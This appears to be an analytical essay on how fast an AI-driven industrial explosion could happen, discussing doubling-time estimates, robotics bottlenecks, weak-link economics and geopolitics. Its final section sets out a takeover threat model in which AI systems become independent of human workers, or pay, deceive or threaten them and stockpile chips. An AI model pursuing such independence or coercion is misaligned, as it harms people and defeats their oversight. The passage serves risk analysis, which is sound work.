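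The two estimates also reach one year for different reasons. Davidson and Hadshar start at two years and get to one by assuming better AI management. Binder assumes no such improvement, and his result is faster than their unadjusted figure largely because the economy he models concentrates on industries that help it grow. In the United States in 2022, by contrast, the chemical industry held a quarter of manufacturing capital and machinery makers only 6%.

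The robot payback estimate uses different data from the other two estimates, namely wages and the price of a robot. It gives five months before factory costs are included. The allowance for those costs is so rough that it could produce almost any answer between one and two years, so this estimate adds little to the other two.

Data from other countries are a better check. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for the United States and 17 other countries using coarser tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are distorted, the doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. The result therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of American industry, though it could still depend on the method. Binder could not find reliable data for China, where most humanoids are made.

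Binder's tables also show how much each assumption matters. Each row of this table changes one assumption in the case with robot and computing costs, round-the-clock operation and no delays. The consumption row simply halves the growth rate.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years |
| Mining and drilling need five times as much capital | 1.4 years |
| Buildings take an effective two years to start working | 1.4 years |
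| All energy comes from nuclear power | 1.4 years |
| All energy comes from solar power with four-hour batteries | 1.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 1.5 years |
| People consume half of the growth | 1.8 years |

No single change raises the doubling time above two years, but several together would. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little for solar power, so the solar row is too optimistic.

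Every row of the table assumes that machines can already do all the work. This assumption has the largest effect on the results, but the calculation cannot vary it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables show what would happen after full automation, and Binder himself says nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

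The tables help with closure because they cover a whole national economy, so Binder doesn't have to list every part or find the smallest set of machines that could make them all. But he has to assume that the United States could make its current imports with the same methods and at a similar cost.

Binder also has to assume that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output. This is reasonable for steel and concrete but harder to accept for advanced chips. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this objection, and one thought chips could become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. But a shortage of chips could stop production however little they cost, and extra money may not shorten the time it takes to build the lithography machines.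 He added that he had not investigated chips in detail, and that a chip shortage might not show up in his model because it counts chips as part of a larger industry.

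## What can a robotics roadmap add to the case for explosive growth?

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do all the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. He allows that they may be right, but says their prediction is about technology rather than economics. Robotics roadmaps cover that technology, so they can help test the prediction.

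With a good roadmap, forecasters could estimate the order in which robots will learn different jobs, how long factories and supply chains will take to build, and which jobs will stay with people. They could not use it to work out the growth rate after general-purpose robots arrive, because that depends mostly on how productive the machinery is and how much of the output owners reinvest. If the robots arrived in 2040 instead of 2035, Binder's doubling times would be the same, but every doubling would come five years later.

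Lead times are a partial exception, because they affect the growth rate as well as the starting date. Assuming each dollar of capital makes 80 cents of new capital a year, Binder's formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about 13 months if factories take 6 to 9 months to build, as Denain and Rivière expect in China. The doubling time rises to 17 months if factories take two years to build, as in most Western countries.

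A roadmap for factory robots would also leave out much of the work, including construction, which makes up a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Binder expects self-driving excavators and cranes to do some of that work. If robots could run factories but not build them, people would still have to build each new one.

### A measure for each premise

The case for an industrial explosion has four premises, and robotics milestones can test three of them.

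| Premise | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can direct machines in every job that production needs | Hours a robot runs without help, at a worker's speed | ZhaoFeng's humanoids fail about every 33 minutes, at less than half a worker's speed |
| AI can direct machines in every job that production needs | Time and money needed to move a robot to a new task | Leju needs weeks to develop a new skill |
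| Machines are cheap compared with the work they do | Time a robot takes to pay for itself, including installation | ZhaoFeng expects three to four years, if its robots reach a worker's speed |
| Machines can make all their own inputs | Share of robot-making labour that robots do, suppliers included | UBTech does not disclose the share even for its own plant |
| Machines can make all their own inputs | Share of parts that machines make without people | RepRap printers made 70% of their parts, fasteners excluded, but people assembled them |
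| Owners reinvest much of the output | Share of output that goes into new capacity | People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment |

Any estimate of the share of labour automated in robot production has to include labour at the suppliers. Suppose final assembly takes a fifth of all the labour that goes into a robot, and making the gears, motors, chips and metal takes the rest. Even if the assembly plant were fully automated, the industry would still need 80% of its old labour per robot, so the same workforce could make only 25% more robots.

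The last premise is about what owners, voters and governments choose to do. Better robots would give them a reason to invest more, but no robotics milestone can show how much more they would invest.

### How far output can grow while people do part of the work

Suppose 100 people run a factory, and robots take over 95% of the work. The rest is enough work for five people, so the original 100 could run 20 such factories. In general, if people must do a share $h$ of the work and their number is fixed, the limits are:

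$$\text{growth in output} = \frac{1}{h} \qquad \text{doublings} = \log_2 \frac{1}{h}$$

| Share of work left to people | Growth before output stalls | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10.0 |

Incomplete automation therefore allows a lot of growth, but a fast-growing economy would soon reach the limit it sets. If output doubled every year, reducing people's share from 5% to 1% would delay that limit by only 2.3 years. To keep doubling output every year after reaching the limit, the economy would have to halve people's share every year.

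Binder uses the 20-fold figure to argue that a few unautomated tasks matter little, since engineers will probably have automated them by the time output has grown that much. This is plausible, because far more AI labour would be available to work on them. But the last tasks would be left over because they were the hardest, and 4.3 years is a short time to automate them.

He also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. If those jobs were repairing chip-making machines and only one in five of the 95 freed workers could learn them, 19 would join the original five. With 24 qualified workers instead of 100, output could grow 4.8-fold rather than 20-fold.

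The same arithmetic converts robotics milestones into doublings. At ZhaoFeng, a worker loads a part in 15 seconds and the robots succeed 98% of the time. If a person needed one minute to clear each failure, the robots would require 1.2 seconds of human labour per part, or 8% of the original 15 seconds. The same workers could then support about 12 times the output. At 99.99% success, they could support 2,500 times as much, though some other job would limit output long before that.

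Moving robots between tasks takes labour too. Suppose a robot replaced one worker for 2,000 hours a year but needed 200 hours of engineering for each new product. With one new product a year, people would still do 10% of the work. With one every quarter, they would do 40%, and the same workforce could produce only 2.5 times as much. Engineers could spread their work over many identical robots, but that helps much less in small factories with varied products, which are supposed to benefit most from general-purpose robots.

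### Vitamin parts impose the same limit

A fixed supply of a part limits output in the same way. If robot makers use 5% of the world's supply of a chip and nobody can make more, robot production can grow at most 20-fold, and only if all other users give up their share. The present supply of precision reducers leaves humanoid makers room for almost five doublings from their 2025 output, which would take about two and a half years at the recent pace.

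The number of robots in use would keep rising for a while after annual production stopped growing. If suppliers could equip only 500,000 robots a year and each lasted eight years, the total would rise by the same number every year until it levelled off at 4 million.

When several things limit an economy's growth, the tightest limit determines how far it can grow. An economy that needed people for only 1% of the work would still stall after three doublings if its chip supply allowed only eightfold growth. A roadmap that tracked only the robots' skills would not show the chip limit.

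### Does robotics need its own timetable?

Binder thinks capable robots will follow almost automatically from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering call for spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. In his view, an AI that had mastered all remote jobs could also operate machinery. He also doesn't expect robot hands to be a serious obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers could also mount tools directly on a robot's arm.

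A milder version of this view is that robotics may lag, but only briefly. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction that, once AI research was automated, the automated researchers would solve all the remaining bottlenecks, including robotics.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect an industrial explosion, but they expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, recordings of them are expensive to collect, and the real world adds complications that don't arise in software. They estimate that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years, while the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Brooks's argument about touch is another reason to expect a lag, at least in assembly.

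Part of the disagreement comes from defining AGI as AI that can do every remote job, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. If the definition includes teleoperation, AGI can control robots by definition, but it will not arrive until AI has learned to do so. If the definition excludes teleoperation, Binder needs evidence that skills learned in animation or engineering transfer to fitting a connector.

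The evidence so far suggests that AI's gains in reasoning do not transfer easily to physical work. AI systems have proved long-standing open problems in mathematics, while ZhaoFeng's humanoids still take more than twice as long as a worker to load a bearing part. This does not refute Binder, who says that current systems are not close to AGI. But his prosthesis example is weaker than it looks, because the user of a cable-driven hook feels the cable's tension through a shoulder harness and so has a crude sense of force, which many robot grippers lack.

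Researchers could separate control problems from hardware problems by having a person do a job by hand and then through a robot, and then having the robot do it alone. The difference between the person's two results would measure how much performance is lost to the hardware and the operator's controls. The difference between the teleoperated and autonomous results would measure the possible gain from better AI. In Siemens's packing trial, even an AI that matched the operators' control of the arms could not have shaken or curled the bag the way a worker does.

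Slow physical trials are a bigger problem for testing durability than for testing skills. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.99% of the time takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At 40 seconds each, one robot would need two weeks and 1,000 robots would need 20 minutes. But showing that a hand lasts 16,000 hours takes almost two years of continuous running, however many robots are tested, unless engineers can speed up the wear realistically. AI researchers would have the same difficulty.

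A shortage of data might also correct itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they collect data. If the economy needs every task and one cannot easily substitute for another, capital flows disproportionately to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks substitute for each other easily enough, automation can remain confined to those with plenty of data. Factories resemble the first case, since a robot without a gearbox is useless however cheap its software is. The result supports the view that companies will eventually pay for touch data, but it does not show how long they will take to collect it.

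Robotics therefore probably needs a separate timetable that allows for faster progress in AI. A useful roadmap would give two sets of dates for hands, durability tests and factories, one assuming that people continue to do the research and the other assuming that AI can do all the research that does not require handling anything. If the second set of dates came only a year or two after AGI, Binder's shortcut would add little error to a forecast.

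### The weak-links objection

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the most detailed economic case for slow growth. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so that unlimited output of most tasks cannot make up for a shortage of the rest. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs them in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and calculate what would happen if machines did 95% of tasks without limit and never did the other 5%:

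$$\text{growth in output} = 20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.3, output grows only 3.6-fold, compared with Binder's 20-fold, mainly because this formula leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged. If all the freed workers moved to those tasks and did them as well as the workers already there, output would grow by another factor of 20, or 72-fold in total. Binder's figure assumes that all the freed workers move and that tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. Whether the limit is nearer 4-fold or 72-fold depends largely on which tasks remain and who can do them.

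Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their full simulation, which also includes automated research. They run it in two versions:

- If machines improve as they have across American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

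Bayesian Investor, a critic who attended the talk where Jones presented this work, expects automation to come sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives 13% by 2040 as the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model improves all tasks from a single stock of ideas, although companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also objects that it leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow through investment. These are fair criticisms, though Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are also uncertain because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation were half the rate in those answers, their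 minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The two sides disagree less about full automation than their forecasts suggest. Once machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends only on capital and growth explodes, much as in Binder's. The two sides mainly disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring, which is a robotics problem, has much to do with building factories.

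Another difference is that Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti study income, which includes services. If physical goods made up half of spending and became unlimited, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, total income would only double. Robots and steel could therefore double every year while GDP grew modestly. Cold Takes' *Weak point in Most Important Century* similarly argues that automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing, might be enough for explosive growth in energy and materials.

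*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* points out that even a permanent bottleneck could allow a burst of very fast growth. A 20-fold increase over 10 years averages 35% a year, above the 30% threshold economists often use for explosive growth. The same increase over 30 years averages about 10% a year. The weak-links objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that GDP will grow explosively soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that physical production could.

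### History, adjustment, adoption and regulation

*The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023) debates whether advanced AI would break with past growth. Growth stayed near 2% a year through earlier industrial revolutions, which gives some reason to expect the same again. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth. Steady growth was partly the result of continuing automation, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if automation were completed.

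The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the theory that the ideas an economy produces drive its growth. This criticism matters for forecasts that rely on automated research, but it has little bearing on Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas once machines can do the work.

Adjustment costs are a better objection to Binder's one-year doubling time. These are the losses a firm or economy incurs by expanding quickly, such as idle equipment and higher prices for scarce machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder replies that they delay growth by years rather than decades. If people reinvested at most 30% of output and new equipment took a year to start working, energy production would take 6.7 years to double. Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most are houses or already in use.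 Reinvesting more than about 70% would not speed growth further, because the industries that make machinery could not expand any faster.

His reply is convincing about the broad timescale but too optimistic about the first doubling. Real investors lack the foresight of the model's planner, and the model has no separate limit on the number of integrators. Six or seven years for that doubling seems at least as plausible as his central estimate of about four.

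Slow adoption could add to this. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, and notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. That comparison works for office software, but a factory robot has to fit into a production line. If moving it to a new job took an hour, a factory could use robots much as it uses temporary staff, but if it took months, robots would spread like other machinery. So the milestone that would best test Binder's reply is a reduction in the time needed to move a robot to a new job.

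Economic models often leave out regulation. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, accounts for bottlenecks between tasks and for resources that investment cannot expand, but it omits laws that reserve occupations such as judge or lawyer for people. Those laws would hardly affect a steelworks, though safety rules and building permits would. Binder argues that if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and collect the profits.

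This may be true of robots that do a few profitable jobs, but an industrial explosion also requires closure. A country with permissive rules but no chip industry would depend on foreign suppliers, whose governments could block exports. A few countries that controlled essential parts could slow the growth considerably if they cooperated and nobody found a substitute. The share of parts a country can make itself therefore matters to regulators as well as engineers.

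### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. Binder argues that this advantage would extend to weapons, and that even a country with few people could become a major military power because it would need hardly any workers or soldiers.

The advantage would be smaller at first. If the leader's first doubling took 4.3 years, as in one of Binder's cases, the leader would produce at most 1.4 times as much energy as its rival after two years. The gap would approach fourfold only once the leader's production was doubling every year. The leader's weapons production could pull ahead sooner, because machinery and metals expand much faster than energy in the model.

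A country also needs less of a lead if it starts with more factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect the United States to lead if better software alone can make AI improve rapidly, because it has most of the computing power. If progress also requires robots to build chip factories, they expect power to be spread more widely. China and the Gulf states would have a better chance, since they can expand industry quickly and have fewer regulatory obstacles. Authoritarian governments might also be able to make people save more.

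Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that a country could lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. If robotics lagged AGI by several years, rivals would have that time to catch up in AI before the leader could turn its advantage into factories. The podcast also discusses whether one country could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. A country that began with a quarter of world production would match the combined output of the others after 1.6 doublings if they did not grow. They probably would grow, so the result depends on how quickly they could copy the technology and obtain the parts.

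### When AI systems could do without workers

Timing also affects the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring the danger sooner. At present, AI systems depend on people to run power stations, replace failed equipment and make chips, so a system that disabled its human workforce would soon stop running.

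Explosive growth and independence from people require different things. An economy in which people do 5% of the work can grow 20-fold, but it cannot run without them if that 5% includes repairing the power grid. An independent system does not have to grow fast. If each dollar of machinery made 80 cents of goods a year and 10% of the machinery wore out each year, the system would have to reinvest only an eighth of its output to maintain itself. The risk from such a system would therefore remain even if economists are right that growth will be slow.

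AI systems' dependence on people is also an imperfect safeguard. They could pay, deceive or threaten workers into doing the remaining jobs, and a stockpile of chips would let them postpone making their own. They could also do serious damage before they had any robots. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some risks forward, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. For example, a person could misuse an AI with superhuman programming ability to attack the financial system.

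Governments could also come to depend less on people. Binder argues that rulers have had to take account of citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue. As with AI takeover, robot sales would give little warning of this. Regulators would learn more from the share of repairs that machines complete without people, and from how long a power station, chip factory or robot plant could keep running without workers.
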